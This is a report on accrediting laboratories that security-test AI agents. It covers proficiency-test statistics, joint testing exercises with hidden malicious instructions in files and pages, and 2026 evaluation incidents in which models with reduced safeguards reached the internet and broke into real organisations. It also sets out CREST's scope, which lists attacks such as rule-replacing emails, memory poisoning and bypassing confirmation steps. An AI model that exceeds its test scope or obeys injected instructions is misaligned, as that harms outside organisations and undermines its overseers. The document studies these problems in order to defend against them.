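In proficiency testing, an organiser gives several laboratories the same item and scores their answers. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network for analytical chemistry, explains the usual scores. The organiser compares the answers with an assigned value, which it can fix in advance, for example from a reference laboratory's result, or derive from the participants' own results. Using participants' results is risky in a new field, because most laboratories could make the same mistake.

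One common score is E_n, the difference between the two results divided by the root of the sum of their squared expanded uncertainties:

E_n = (candidate's result − reference result) / √(U_candidate² + U_reference²)

Here *U* is the expanded uncertainty, normally twice the standard uncertainty, which gives a range with about 95% confidence. Eurachem counts a result as acceptable if E_n is between −1 and 1.

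Suppose a reference laboratory attacks an agent 200 times and succeeds 12 times, a rate of 6%. A candidate for accreditation follows the same procedure and succeeds 24 times in 200, a rate of 12%. If the attempts are independent, the standard uncertainty of a rate *p* from *n* attempts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Doubling it gives an expanded uncertainty of 3.36 percentage points for the reference laboratory and 4.60 for the candidate:

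E_n = (12 − 6) / √(4.60² + 3.36²) = 6 / 5.69 ≈ 1.05

The candidate narrowly fails. With 23 successes its score would have been 0.98, a pass.

An accreditation body shouldn't give much weight to such a narrow failure. Eurachem also describes the zeta score, which uses standard instead of expanded uncertainties and is therefore twice as large here, about 2.1. A zeta score between 2 and 3 is only a warning. Two equally good laboratories would also get an E_n outside the limits about 5% of the time, so in a round with 20 good laboratories, one would probably fail by chance.

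A pass is also weak evidence at this sample size. A candidate whose procedure doubled the success rate would still pass nearly half the time. With 2,000 attempts each and the same percentages, E_n would be about 3.3 and the disagreement would be clear.

A laboratory can get a better E_n by making fewer attempts. If the candidate had made only 50 attempts and succeeded six times, its rate would still be 12%, but its larger uncertainty would lower E_n to about 0.6. The organiser therefore has to set a minimum number of attempts or a maximum uncertainty. ISO (2022), the standard on statistics for proficiency testing, has a clause on evaluating the uncertainties that participants report.

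A bigger difficulty is that E_n penalizes high and low results equally. That is right if both laboratories sent the same emails, because a difference points to a fault in someone's setup or scoring. But if each wrote its own emails, the candidate could fail for being the better attacker. E_n therefore suits a fixed set of attacks, and open-ended red teaming needs another kind of comparison, such as how many planted weaknesses each team finds.

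Accreditors could also have experts review a laboratory's work, as NVLAP already does for Common Criteria laboratories. Under the rules in NIST (2008), experts spent a week reviewing one of the laboratory's evaluations. If a laboratory twice in a row fell short of the highest level in its scope, NVLAP reduced the scope to the level it had demonstrated. Experts reviewing a red team's work could check whether the team had followed up promising leads.

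### A test item that doesn't change

In a proficiency-testing round for water laboratories, the organiser can fill identical bottles from one tank and post them to the participants. When the test item is an AI agent, the organiser has to keep the model, instructions, filters, tools and simulated inbox the same for every laboratory until the round ends.

Giving every laboratory the same agent to test is difficult if the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer might strengthen a filter between one laboratory's test in March and another's in June, and E_n would then measure the change in the product. It might also withdraw the model before the last laboratory has finished. To detect changes, the reference laboratory could test the agent at the beginning and end of the round and discard the round if its own result had changed. All the laboratories could also test in the same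 week, but a laboratory that applied for accreditation a year later could not take part.

The organiser can send every laboratory the same copy of an open-weights model, one whose files anyone can download, and keep it indefinitely. But these models may be easier to attack than the agents customers buy, which would make the test less demanding. A model also becomes less useful for testing laboratories as participants learn which attacks work and discuss them.

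Recorded runs are the easiest test item to keep stable. The organiser could send every laboratory the same 200 transcripts and ask which attacks succeeded. This would test only the laboratories' scoring, but international exercises on agents suggest that scoring is a good thing to test first.

### The joint testing exercises

Government AI institutes have come closest to an interlaboratory comparison of agent tests. Their network, now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, held its first two joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The second exercise was about how to test models in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

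The network published its third exercise, on agents, on 17 July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. The full report is Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

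In Singapore's strand, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful, and others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. The agents used simulated tools. An agent passed a hidden-instruction task if it neither carried out the instruction nor refused the harmless task. The larger model passed 46% of all tasks on average and the smaller one 23%.

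The exercise was not a proficiency test, because Singapore ran the main tests for everyone and the other institutes mostly scored the results in their own languages. If the agents did worse in one language than another, the cause could have been the agent, the translation or the institute doing the scoring. Each model was also run only once in each language. With 156 tasks, a 46% pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way from chance alone. Seah and colleagues say they were mainly interested in methods, and they warn against reading too much into exact figures.

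The study's most useful finding for accreditation is that two language models scored runs less reliably than people did. One disagreed with the human verdict on the same runs in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, while some of the models marked it as a pass. People also disagreed with one another about the same run.

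Disagreements on individual runs can partly cancel out in an overall rate. But the model scorers were usually more lenient than people, so two laboratories with different scorers could easily differ by more than the six-percentage-point difference that led to the candidate failing in the example. A proficiency-test organiser would have to agree on a detailed scoring guide before it could learn anything about the laboratories' other skills.

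The exercise also suggests which other details laboratories need to match. South Korea varied the larger model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and saw no significant effect on the pass rate. The tools mattered more, as a simulated GitHub search tool didn't accept a common form of search, and in English the agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent that fails a task hasn't necessarily resisted an attack, so every laboratory in a comparison would need the same working tools.

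The network could turn its next exercise into a proficiency test without much new equipment. Each institute would independently run the same package several times and submit its results before seeing anyone else's.

### Facilities and the 2026 incidents

An agent can act on real systems during a test if the laboratory fails to isolate it. In the hospital's case, a successful attack might cause a badly isolated copy to email real patients. Several such failures happened in 2026, in tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers often reduce a model's safeguards for these tests to measure its full ability.

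Irregular, an Israeli startup with about 45 employees, ran tests involving models from four developers, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. A configuration error gave the models internet access, although at least some of them had been told in their instructions that they had none. They then broke into the systems of real organisations. In one test, the target's made-up name matched a real website.

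Anthropic discovered the problem after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had reached outside systems during an in-house evaluation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of its test runs, which the company began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations that day and soon found six runs, the earliest in April, in which its models had broken into three organisations. It notified Irregular and those organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything.

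Irregular told OpenAI about a related case on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) made it public on 4 August. Meta confirmed its own case the same week. Google confirmed its case, which involved incidents in May, only in September, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Irregular said it had informed the developers in late July.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, says that the public cases all came from one evaluation scenario and were not separate incidents. But Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". His view is more useful to an accreditation body, because it needs to know how many organisations the tests affected as well as how many faults caused the damage.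 Irregular also wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, which is hard to reconcile with Google's confirmation a month later.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a conference in November that the company had fixed the error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The more serious failure was that nobody noticed the incidents for months. They were also so rare that an assessor who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six runs. A sample of old records will probably look fine, so an assessor has to test the isolation directly.

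UK AISI had a different problem, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber test between 25 and 28 July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm. But the institute had no monitoring specific to the test, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it appear that no permitted solution existed.

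### Corrective steps

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It also promised more manual review, a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and a white paper. UK AISI said that staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and that it would introduce monitoring that can block actions as they happen. OpenAI promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, stop conditions and incident notification.

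Anthropic published the most detailed rules, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and has since resumed them under these rules. Testers should block internet access by default and check the block before every evaluation. They should look for weaknesses in the test environment beforehand, under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. Their instructions should tell the model what it must not do rather than what it cannot do, since a statement such as "you have no internet access" may turn out to be false. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes outside the test's scope.

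These practices would be a good starting point for an accreditation requirement, although a developer wrote them for its own suppliers and they leave open whether models should have internet access during tests. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. That is a fair point, since a sealed environment might understate what a model can do. Even so, Semafor reports that Irregular has now cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. A total ban seems too strict for an accreditation requirement, but a laboratory that wants to allow access should have to show that its monitoring can stop a run in time.

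### What an accreditation requirement would need to say

The facilities clause of ISO/IEC 17025 is mainly about conditions that could spoil a result, such as dust or vibration. For AI agents, a supplement would also have to protect outsiders from the test. The 2026 cases suggest these requirements:

| Subject | What the laboratory would have to do | What the assessor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Block outside connections by default, record the reason for any exception, and verify the isolation before each evaluation | Whether a harmless connection attempt from inside the environment fails |
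| Test design | State what the agent may and may not touch, confirm that a permitted solution exists, and check made-up names against real ones | The instructions for several tests, and the date of the last name check |
| Monitoring | Watch every run with a monitor that knows its scope, and have a person available who can stop it | How long staff take to react to a harmless, unannounced breach of scope |
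| Incident reporting | Stop the test, preserve the records, and notify everyone affected by a fixed deadline | Past incidents, and a practice exercise |
| Confidentiality | Restrict access to unreleased models, transcripts and working attacks, and agree in advance who will hear about an incident | Contracts, access lists and deleted accounts |

The requirements should also make one person responsible for verifying the isolation. Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, and neither company knew the connection was open. A written rule about isolation does little good if each company assumes the other has checked.

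The strictness of the precautions should depend on the test. A model with reduced safeguards and instructions to break into a network needs every precaution in the table. The hospital's agent is less dangerous, but its test environment should still have no route to the real mail server or patient database.

Deadlines for reporting incidents could depend on who needs to act. UK AISI's response shows that an hour can be enough to stop a test once someone has noticed a problem. The laboratory should next tell affected organisations, within a day if possible, because they may need to change stolen passwords. It should then tell the accreditation body and every developer that used the same environment. UK AISI notified OpenAI on 3 August, six days after it detected the activity.

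The confidentiality rules in clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 17025 could hinder these reports. They allow disclosure if the law requires it or a contract authorises it, but an organisation that an agent has broken into is normally neither the laboratory's customer nor a party to the contract. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that an Irregular spokesperson declined to "go into further details" when a journalist asked whether other clients had the same problem. Google had not yet confirmed its incidents.

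Laboratories also have good reasons to keep secrets. If the firm that tested the hospital's agent leaked the one email that works 24% of the time, anyone who found it could use it. Evaluators are vulnerable to ordinary theft too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, disclosed that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key to its account for publicly available models, after a fault left one researcher's server open to the internet. Some sensitive model outputs were accessible in principle, though METR believes the attacker did not see them.

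A supplement could satisfy both needs by separating the facts of an incident from the details of the test. Every contract would have to let the laboratory tell affected organisations what had happened and what to fix, and tell other developers which test environment was at fault. Transcripts, working attacks and facts about unreleased models would stay confidential unless an investigator needed them. Irregular itself recommends agreeing on a framework for sharing transcripts before anything goes wrong. If a developer refused these terms, an accredited laboratory would have to turn down the work or do it outside its accreditation.

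## How accredited testing has performed in computer security

Requirements like these help only if assessors notice when a laboratory breaks them, and if laboratories that follow them find the flaws that matter. Computer security offers some evidence on both points, because governments and the payment industry have relied on approved laboratories for many years.

A certified product can turn out to be insecure for three reasons. The laboratory may have done the work badly, for example by skipping tests. It may have followed the method properly, but the method didn't cover the flaw. Or the certificate may have been accurate, but buyers thought it covered more than it did. Accreditation directly addresses only poor laboratory work, because the owner of the certification scheme usually chooses the method and decides what the certificate covers.

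### Ciber and the voting machines

Until 2006, the National Association of State Election Directors accredited the laboratories that tested voting machines in the United States. Wyle Laboratories tested the machines, and Ciber tested the software that combined the machines' results. Ciber had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, according to *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007).

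The association's accreditation had a respectable basis. Its handbook drew on the predecessor of ISO/IEC 17025, and the association had used the standard itself to guide its assessments since 2001 (Freeman, 2007, *EAC Interim Accreditation Program*). In July 2006, the federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) took over accreditation and hired Freeman to reassess the laboratories. He visited Ciber and Wyle between 17 and 22 July.

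Freeman (2006) reported in *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report* that Ciber's laboratory was a small branch office that didn't follow its own quality procedures. It had no standard test methods, and tended to use the vendor's tests or make up new ones for each product. Its reports described the work so briefly that a reader couldn't tell whether Ciber had completed all the tests. When Freeman compared Ciber's reports with the other laboratory's, he found tests that neither had done because each expected the other to do them.

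The EAC accredited Wyle and a third laboratory, SysTest, in August 2006, but not Ciber. In September it told Ciber to develop standardised tests and stop relying on manufacturers' test plans, according to *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application* (Wilkey, 2007). Freeman returned in December and found significant improvements, but also faults that Ciber had not corrected. Some of Ciber's answers in January 2007 were only "TBD".

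On 1 February, Wilkey (2007) sent Ciber a list of 31 items, a few of which needed no action. One item required Ciber to develop a security test method. Ciber had also admitted that it was unaware of many of the requirements because it had expected Wyle to cover them.

The EAC ended Ciber's application in June 2007 because Ciber had not reported a change in key staff, as Davidson (2007) told state officials. Two employees, including the laboratory's director, had moved to Wyle. Davidson also mentioned the unresolved faults, but the EAC never formally rejected Ciber for poor testing. Davidson said the interim programme had already closed and there was no value in continuing.

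The case shows that a short assessment can catch bad work without the assessor having to find a flaw in a voting machine himself. Freeman worked alone and didn't have time to go through every item on his checklist. He asked staff to show him the test method for each group of requirements, and to let him watch some tests if the laboratory had a voting system on site. The assessment of source code review included a small sample of code with known problems.

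Ciber's lack of standard test methods was an obvious fault, and assessors before 2006 had either missed it or accepted it. Freeman assessed the laboratory and not its customers' products, so the assessment doesn't prove that any particular machine was insecure. But it means that election officials could not rely on Ciber's reports to show that a machine had gone through all the required tests.

Nobody told local officials about Ciber's status, and California and other states relied on a Ciber report that dismissed security flaws computer experts had demonstrated, according to InternetNews' *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab*. Drew's article appeared on 4 January 2007, about two months after the national elections. An accreditation body that finds a serious fault protects buyers much less if it doesn't disclose the finding.

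Ciber then applied for accreditation from NVLAP, which also assesses Common Criteria laboratories. When NVLAP visited in December 2007, Ciber had partial drafts of fewer than ten test cases and still had no test methods for security (Hoolihan and Freeman, 2007, *NVLAP On-Site Assessment Report*).

NVLAP recorded 20 nonconformities and accredited Ciber five months later, on 16 May 2008. According to NIST (2008), Ciber sent revised policies and procedures in January, which resolved 13 of the nonconformities, and more detail in April, which resolved the rest. The most important addition was a table matching test procedures to requirements. NIST does not mention a second visit to watch Ciber use the new procedures. Documents can correct a missing policy, but they are weak evidence that a team can find security flaws.

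### An accredited laboratory loses its accreditation

SysTest was in the first group of laboratories that NVLAP accredited for voting systems in 2007, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008). During a routine visit in March 2008, NVLAP's assessors found problems with SysTest's test methods. EAC staff also raised problems with the test reports SysTest sent them.

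In October, eight people from NVLAP, other parts of NIST and the EAC spent three days watching SysTest work. NIST's *NVLAP Suspends Accreditation of SysTest Labs* (2008) says the testers appeared to be running the tests for the first time. Three test methods failed because of faulty procedures, tester error or unfamiliarity with the setup. The visitors also noticed anomalies that the testers had not reported.

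SysTest said its policy was to validate its methods while testing customers' equipment, so if a test failed, nobody could be sure whether the equipment or the method was at fault. Experienced testers had also moved to other work, and an employee had given a customer the impression that its equipment would pass.

NVLAP suspended SysTest Labs' accreditation on 28 October 2008. When the EAC moved to suspend the lab too, SysTest Labs (2008) disputed the grounds, starting with the claim about assurances to manufacturers. NVLAP lifted its suspension on 26 February 2009, after another three-day visit. By then SysTest had validated its methods, changed its team and trained its staff in professional ethics, according to NIST's *Reinstatement of Accreditation of SysTest Labs, Incorporated* (2009). NIST added that nobody had alleged a direct breach of ethics.

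This case is the best evidence in the voting cases that accreditation can work. NVLAP found the problems, imposed a penalty that mattered to the laboratory, and checked the corrections by watching tests. The suspension came about seven months after the first visit, and the EAC helped by reading the laboratory's reports. But NVLAP had accredited SysTest only the year before. Either the laboratory had declined quickly as its staff changed, or the original assessment had missed weaknesses that became obvious once a larger team watched the work.

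### PIN pads and the choice of laboratory

Shop customers paying by chip card type their PIN into a terminal designed to resist tampering. In 2008, the Cambridge researchers Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson published practical attacks on two certified and widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Their paper, *Thinking inside the box*, concluded that both the tamper-proofing and the certification process were unsatisfactory.

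The researchers didn't need to defeat the main protections. According to the University of Cambridge, the card sends its details to the terminal, and the terminal sends the PIN to the card for checking, both unencrypted. A wire attached to that connection can record both. On the Ingenico, the researchers reached the connection through a compartment for changing SIM cards.

An attack on such a terminal should have cost $25,000, according to the paper, as quoted in IT Pro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*. The researchers needed a bent paperclip, a needle, a short piece of wire and some practice. They notified the industry in November 2007. In February 2008 they sent questions to both manufacturers, Visa, the British payments association APACS and the intelligence agency GCHQ, but Ingenico did not reply.

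Two of the researchers and a colleague later offered an explanation for such failures in *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012). They trace most security certification standards in banking back to the Ware Report, written in 1970 by a US Department of Defense task force on protecting classified information. According to a summary in Light Blue Touchpaper, they argue that today's schemes failed to follow the report's recommendations, and that this helps to explain why flaws in certified banking systems went unnoticed. Part of their argument is that vendors who choose and pay a laboratory will favour a lenient one.

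A company that wants approval for a new terminal has an incentive to choose a lenient laboratory. A strict one might find the exposed connection and force the company to redesign the product, while a lenient one might approve it as it is. Both laboratories' work leads to the same certificate, so shops and banks can't tell the two apart, and the strict laboratory loses customers without gaining anything. If criminals later tap the terminal, most of the immediate loss falls on cardholders, shops or banks, not on the company that chose the laboratory.

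Voting-machine manufacturers also chose their laboratories, according to Route Fifty. EFF, an American digital rights group, reported regular criticism of the testing process, which was largely closed and paid for by the vendors. Ciber's use of vendors' tests and SysTest's assurance to a client could have resulted from this conflict of interest, but also from a shortage of skilled staff. Ciber's director blamed the parent company for not allowing enough time for quality management. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence that the conflict of interest affects results, because the same audit firms reported more pollution when the factory no longer chose or paid them.

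Accreditation limits this problem by setting a minimum standard. If assessors enforce it, vendors can't choose a laboratory as poor as Ciber was in 2006. They can still choose the most lenient accredited laboratory, and accreditation gives them no reason to choose a better one.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Secure chips in passports, bank cards and login keys go through the most demanding evaluations in the Common Criteria system. Infineon, a German manufacturer, is one of the largest suppliers. Researchers have found two serious flaws in the software library on its chips, both in products that had been through many years of certification.

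The first, known as ROCA, affected keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and the key is secure only if outsiders can't work out the primes. Infineon's library generated primes with a particular structure, which made it practical to work them out for common key lengths using only the public key, without access to the chip. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) estimated in *ROCA* that this would cost, in the worst case, $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

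The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. The researchers found it in January 2017, told Infineon at the start of February, and made it public on 16 October. By then they had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys. They found the flaw by generating a large number of keys on smartcards, exporting them and studying their statistical properties, without taking a chip apart or reverse-engineering the software. This is particularly awkward for the evaluators, because a laboratory could have used the same method.

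EUCLEAK was much harder to find. It affected ECDSA, a method for digital signatures. For every signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and computes its inverse modulo a large public number *N*. If *d* is the private key, *h* a number derived from the message, and *r* and *s* the two parts of the signature, then:

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to find the private key from a single signature:

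d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod N

On Infineon's chips, the time taken to compute the inverse depended on the numbers used. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, measured a chip's electromagnetic signals as it worked and used the timing differences to recover the key. The attacker needs expensive equipment, a few minutes with the device, and then a day of computation. Better software could cut that day to less than an hour. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites.

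Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the affected chips and library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations and just under 30 certificate updates. Independent, accredited laboratories carry out such evaluations. All of these evaluations were at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale for how thoroughly evaluators look for vulnerabilities.

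If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be 0.9^80, or about 0.02%. With a 1% chance each, it would be about 45%. So either each evaluation was very unlikely to find the flaw, or the evaluations weren't independent, or both. Evaluators who use similar lists of known attacks will tend to miss the same things, and a laboratory that examines a new chip may reasonably rely on earlier work if the library hasn't changed. Eighty certificates based on the same approach may therefore provide little more assurance than one.

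Roche works for NinjaLab, a company that tests secure chips, so it benefits from showing that others miss flaws. But the German Federal Office for Information Security, which certifies such products, took the flaw seriously. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products the office had certified apparently had to be certified again with updated software. In 2021, NinjaLab had published a similar attack on older chips from another manufacturer, NXP, which Google used in its Titan login key. That attack required about ten hours with the device.

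### Which kind of failure each case was

Assessors saw for themselves that Ciber and SysTest had done bad work. The other cases are harder for outsiders to classify.

| Case | Most likely failure | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| PIN pads | Bad work, or a method that ignored the connection to the card | The evaluation reports, which should show whether anyone tried to tap the connection |
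| ROCA | A method that didn't examine enough keys, or a certificate that didn't cover key generation | The security target for each chip, and the laboratory's tests of generated keys |
| EUCLEAK | A method that didn't look for timing differences in this calculation | The laboratories' measurements, which should show whether they covered the inverse |

EUCLEAK is probably the clearest case in which the testing method failed. Roche believes it was the first published attack of its kind on this version of the calculation, although researchers had already attacked a related version. A competent laboratory working through known attacks could therefore have missed the weakness. This only partly excuses the laboratories, because evaluators at these levels normally see design documents and source code, while Roche had to reconstruct the calculation from the chip's signals.

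Accreditation could have done little about EUCLEAK. An assessor checks that a laboratory has trained staff, calibrates its equipment and follows the approved method, and the laboratory could have done all of this and still missed the flaw. Finding it required a better method, and improving the method is mainly a job for the scheme owner and the experts who maintain its lists of attacks.

Responsibility is divided differently for AI agents. A laboratory that writes its own attacks also has to validate them, so a weak method is the laboratory's failure too, and an assessor should look for it. But the assessor would notice a missing attack only if they already knew about it.

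ROCA shows how readers can misunderstand a certificate. The security company RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) points out that a Common Criteria certificate covers only a defined "target of evaluation", and nothing else, however closely related. RSA sells security products, but its description of the system is correct. A bank that bought a certified chip might assume the certificate covered every function of the chip. If key generation was outside the target, the bank would have had weak keys even if the laboratory's work was faultless.

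This explanation is sometimes too convenient. A buyer of a secure chip wants its keys to be secure, so a certificate that excludes key generation isn't much use, even if it states the exclusion accurately. If the evaluation did cover key generation, the explanation doesn't apply. Accreditation can require a laboratory to describe its work clearly, but the scheme owner decides whether a product can get a certificate with an important function left out.

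### What defenders of accredited testing can reply

The best reply to these cases is that they show only the failures, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. When a laboratory finds a flaw during an evaluation, the manufacturer normally fixes it before the product goes on sale, and the public never hears about it. Suppose laboratories examined chips with 100 serious flaws and found 95. Outsiders would eventually discover some of the remaining five, and each would look like proof that certification doesn't work.

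Confidentiality makes it hard to check the argument that accredited testing has successes outsiders don't see. Manufacturers have good reasons not to publicize the flaws in their early designs, but a scheme owner could publish totals without naming products. It could report, for example, how many evaluations led to a security fix and how serious the flaws were. If most evaluations led only to changes in the documents, the argument would look much weaker.

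A second reply is that these cases include no comparison group. Chips that no laboratory has examined may have more flaws than certified ones. Researchers also have reasons to target certified products, which are widespread and more impressive to break, so the number of published attacks is weak evidence of relative security. Even Roche advises people to keep using a vulnerable YubiKey rather than log in without one, because it still protects them against fake websites, a far more common threat than an attacker with a laboratory and physical access to the key.

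This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that accreditation helps. Certified products could be more secure because of accredited testing or because careful manufacturers are more likely to pay for it. The reply also doesn't show whether accredited laboratories find more problems than unaccredited ones. The voting cases compare laboratories only with written requirements, and all the auditors in the Gujarat experiment held certification, so neither shows this.

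An organiser could compare accredited and unaccredited laboratories directly by giving them the same product with planted flaws, the same access and the same amount of time, then counting the flaws each found and the false alarms each raised. A difference would not prove that accreditation caused it, since better laboratories may be more likely to apply. To check for this, the organiser could test a group of laboratories before they applied and again after they were accredited, alongside others that had not applied. If the applicants did well from the start and improved no more than the others, accreditation would be identifying good laboratories rather than making them better. That would still help a buyer like the hospital, which mainly needs to know whom to hire.

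## Whether any laboratory is accredited to test the security of AI agents

As of 14 October 2026, no laboratory is known to be accredited to test the security of AI agents in the way that laboratories are accredited to test encryption modules or carry out Common Criteria evaluations. Two new programmes come fairly close. CREST, an international cybersecurity body, opened an accreditation for firms that test AI systems in August 2026, and a Singaporean foundation named its first five accredited AI testing firms on 14 October.

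This answer is provisional because it is based on announcements and on what the programmes have published about themselves, not on a search of accreditation bodies' directories of laboratories. Those directories could list a laboratory that never announced its accreditation.

### Four conditions for a full yes

The hospital could rely on a laboratory's accreditation for its agent test if four things were true:

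1. Other accreditation bodies have evaluated the body that grants the accreditation.
2. That body assesses laboratories against a laboratory standard such as ISO/IEC 17025.
3. The published scope names security tests of AI agents.
4. At least one laboratory holds that scope.

Without peer evaluation, the hospital would have to judge the accreditor for itself, which is no easier than judging the laboratory. The laboratory standard matters because it requires laboratories to be impartial, validate their methods and account for uncertainty. An inspection body accredited under ISO/IEC 17020 to examine agents would be close enough, especially for open-ended red teaming. The scope of accreditation has to name agents because a general entry can mislead, as on KPMG's schedule. The programme must also include at least one laboratory that the hospital can hire.

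A single laboratory has to meet all four conditions for the same work, so accreditation for one kind of AI test can't be combined with experience in another.

These conditions determine only how much a buyer can accept without checking, not how skilled the testers are. An excellent red team could fail all of them, and a laboratory that tests with an unimaginative list of 20 emails might one day pass.

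### CREST's accreditation for testing AI systems

CREST, a not-for-profit organisation founded in 2006, writes standards for cybersecurity firms and accredits firms against them. One of its accreditations covers penetration testing, in which a firm attacks a customer's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. On 25 August 2026, CREST launched Security Testing of AI, which is for firms that test systems built on generative AI and large language models (Tarre, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, 2026).

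The standard covers the whole system, not just the model. The table shows how the main parts of the standard's scope apply to the hospital's agent, with examples of what a tester might try.

| Part of the system in CREST's scope | In the hospital's agent | What a tester might try |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The hospital's rules for handling mail | An email that claims to replace those rules |
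| Retrieval and data sources | The inbox and the patient files | Hidden text in a message or an attached letter |
| Memory | Notes the agent keeps between tasks | An instruction that the agent stores today and follows next week |
| Tools and plugins | The functions that open and edit records | A request that makes the agent edit a record it only needed to read |
| Orchestration layer | The software that passes text and actions between the model and its tools | A way around the confirmation box |
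| Downstream systems | Pharmacy software that reads the allergy field | A false entry that spreads to a prescription |

A firm that could do all of this competently could answer most of the hospital's question. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* mentions prompt injection among the attacks that conventional penetration testers may never have encountered. CREST's standard seems closer in subject matter to security testing of agents than any other accreditation.

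The published descriptions refer to generative AI and "LLM-enabled systems", not agents. The difference may be only wording, since a model with memory, tools and an orchestration layer is an agent by most definitions. But "LLM-enabled systems" also covers a chatbot that searches a company's help pages, and testing that chatbot takes much less skill than hijacking an agent that can edit records. The hospital would want to know which kind of system a firm had tested to earn its accreditation.

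CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, staff competence, methods, governance, quality controls and tools, how it identifies risks specific to AI, and the evidence behind its conclusions. Much of this overlaps with ISO/IEC 17025. It is unclear from the accounts of the launch whether a firm must validate its attacks or state the uncertainty of a success rate, or whether a CREST assessor watches the firm attack an AI system. That last point matters because a firm can be accredited on the basis of better documents, as Ciber was.

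Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. The rule makes sense for the hospital, whose agent is connected to software with ordinary security weaknesses. But a small company that only attacks AI models would also have to qualify as a conventional penetration tester, and some of the best people at prompt injection may work for such companies.

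Judging by what it has published, CREST doesn't meet the formal conditions. It assesses firms against its own standard, and the accounts of the launch mention neither ISO/IEC 17025 nor any peer evaluation of CREST by other accreditation bodies. CREST is also a membership organisation whose AI Working Group helped develop the standard. Its members can apply for the accreditation, as can other firms. Involving practitioners is sensible because they know best which attacks work, but they also have an interest in a standard that their own firms can meet. Peer evaluation would give buyers some assurance that CREST keeps that interest in check.

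No firm was publicly known to hold CREST's Security Testing of AI accreditation by early September 2026. Tim Reed, technical director of Sentrium Security, a British CREST member, said at the launch that his company intended to apply. CREST may have accredited firms since early September, so buyers can ask it for a current list.

### The CREST accreditation that ten firms do hold

Ten firms hold a different CREST accreditation with a confusingly similar name, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, which covers how testers use AI in their own work. For example, a firm might use a language model to search a customer's website for weaknesses or to draft its report. CREST checks that qualified people supervise these tools and that the firm uses them responsibly.

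The two accreditations arrived about a month apart. On 28 July 2026, Simpson (2026) announced on CREST's website that applications were open for AI-Enabled Penetration Testing and that more than 50 members had already begun the process. CREST had added two sets of requirements to its existing standards, one on how any accredited firm governs its use of AI and an annex for firms that use AI in penetration tests. Simpson described Security Testing of AI as a separate framework for organisations that test AI systems, which CREST's website still listed as "coming soon" at the time.

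The ten firms that CREST announced in September include Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs and Thoropass, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*, published by Compare the Cloud, correctly distinguishes AI-enabled penetration testing from Security Testing of AI, which it describes as covering "the reverse direction".

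A buyer could still easily confuse them. Suppose one of the ten firms bids for the hospital's test and writes "CREST-accredited for AI penetration testing" on the first page. That is nearly true, but the hospital may well read it as proof that the firm knows how to attack AI agents. The accreditation shows only that the firm supervises its own AI tools properly. The firm could still be a good choice, but the hospital would need other evidence.

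### Singapore's accredited testing firms

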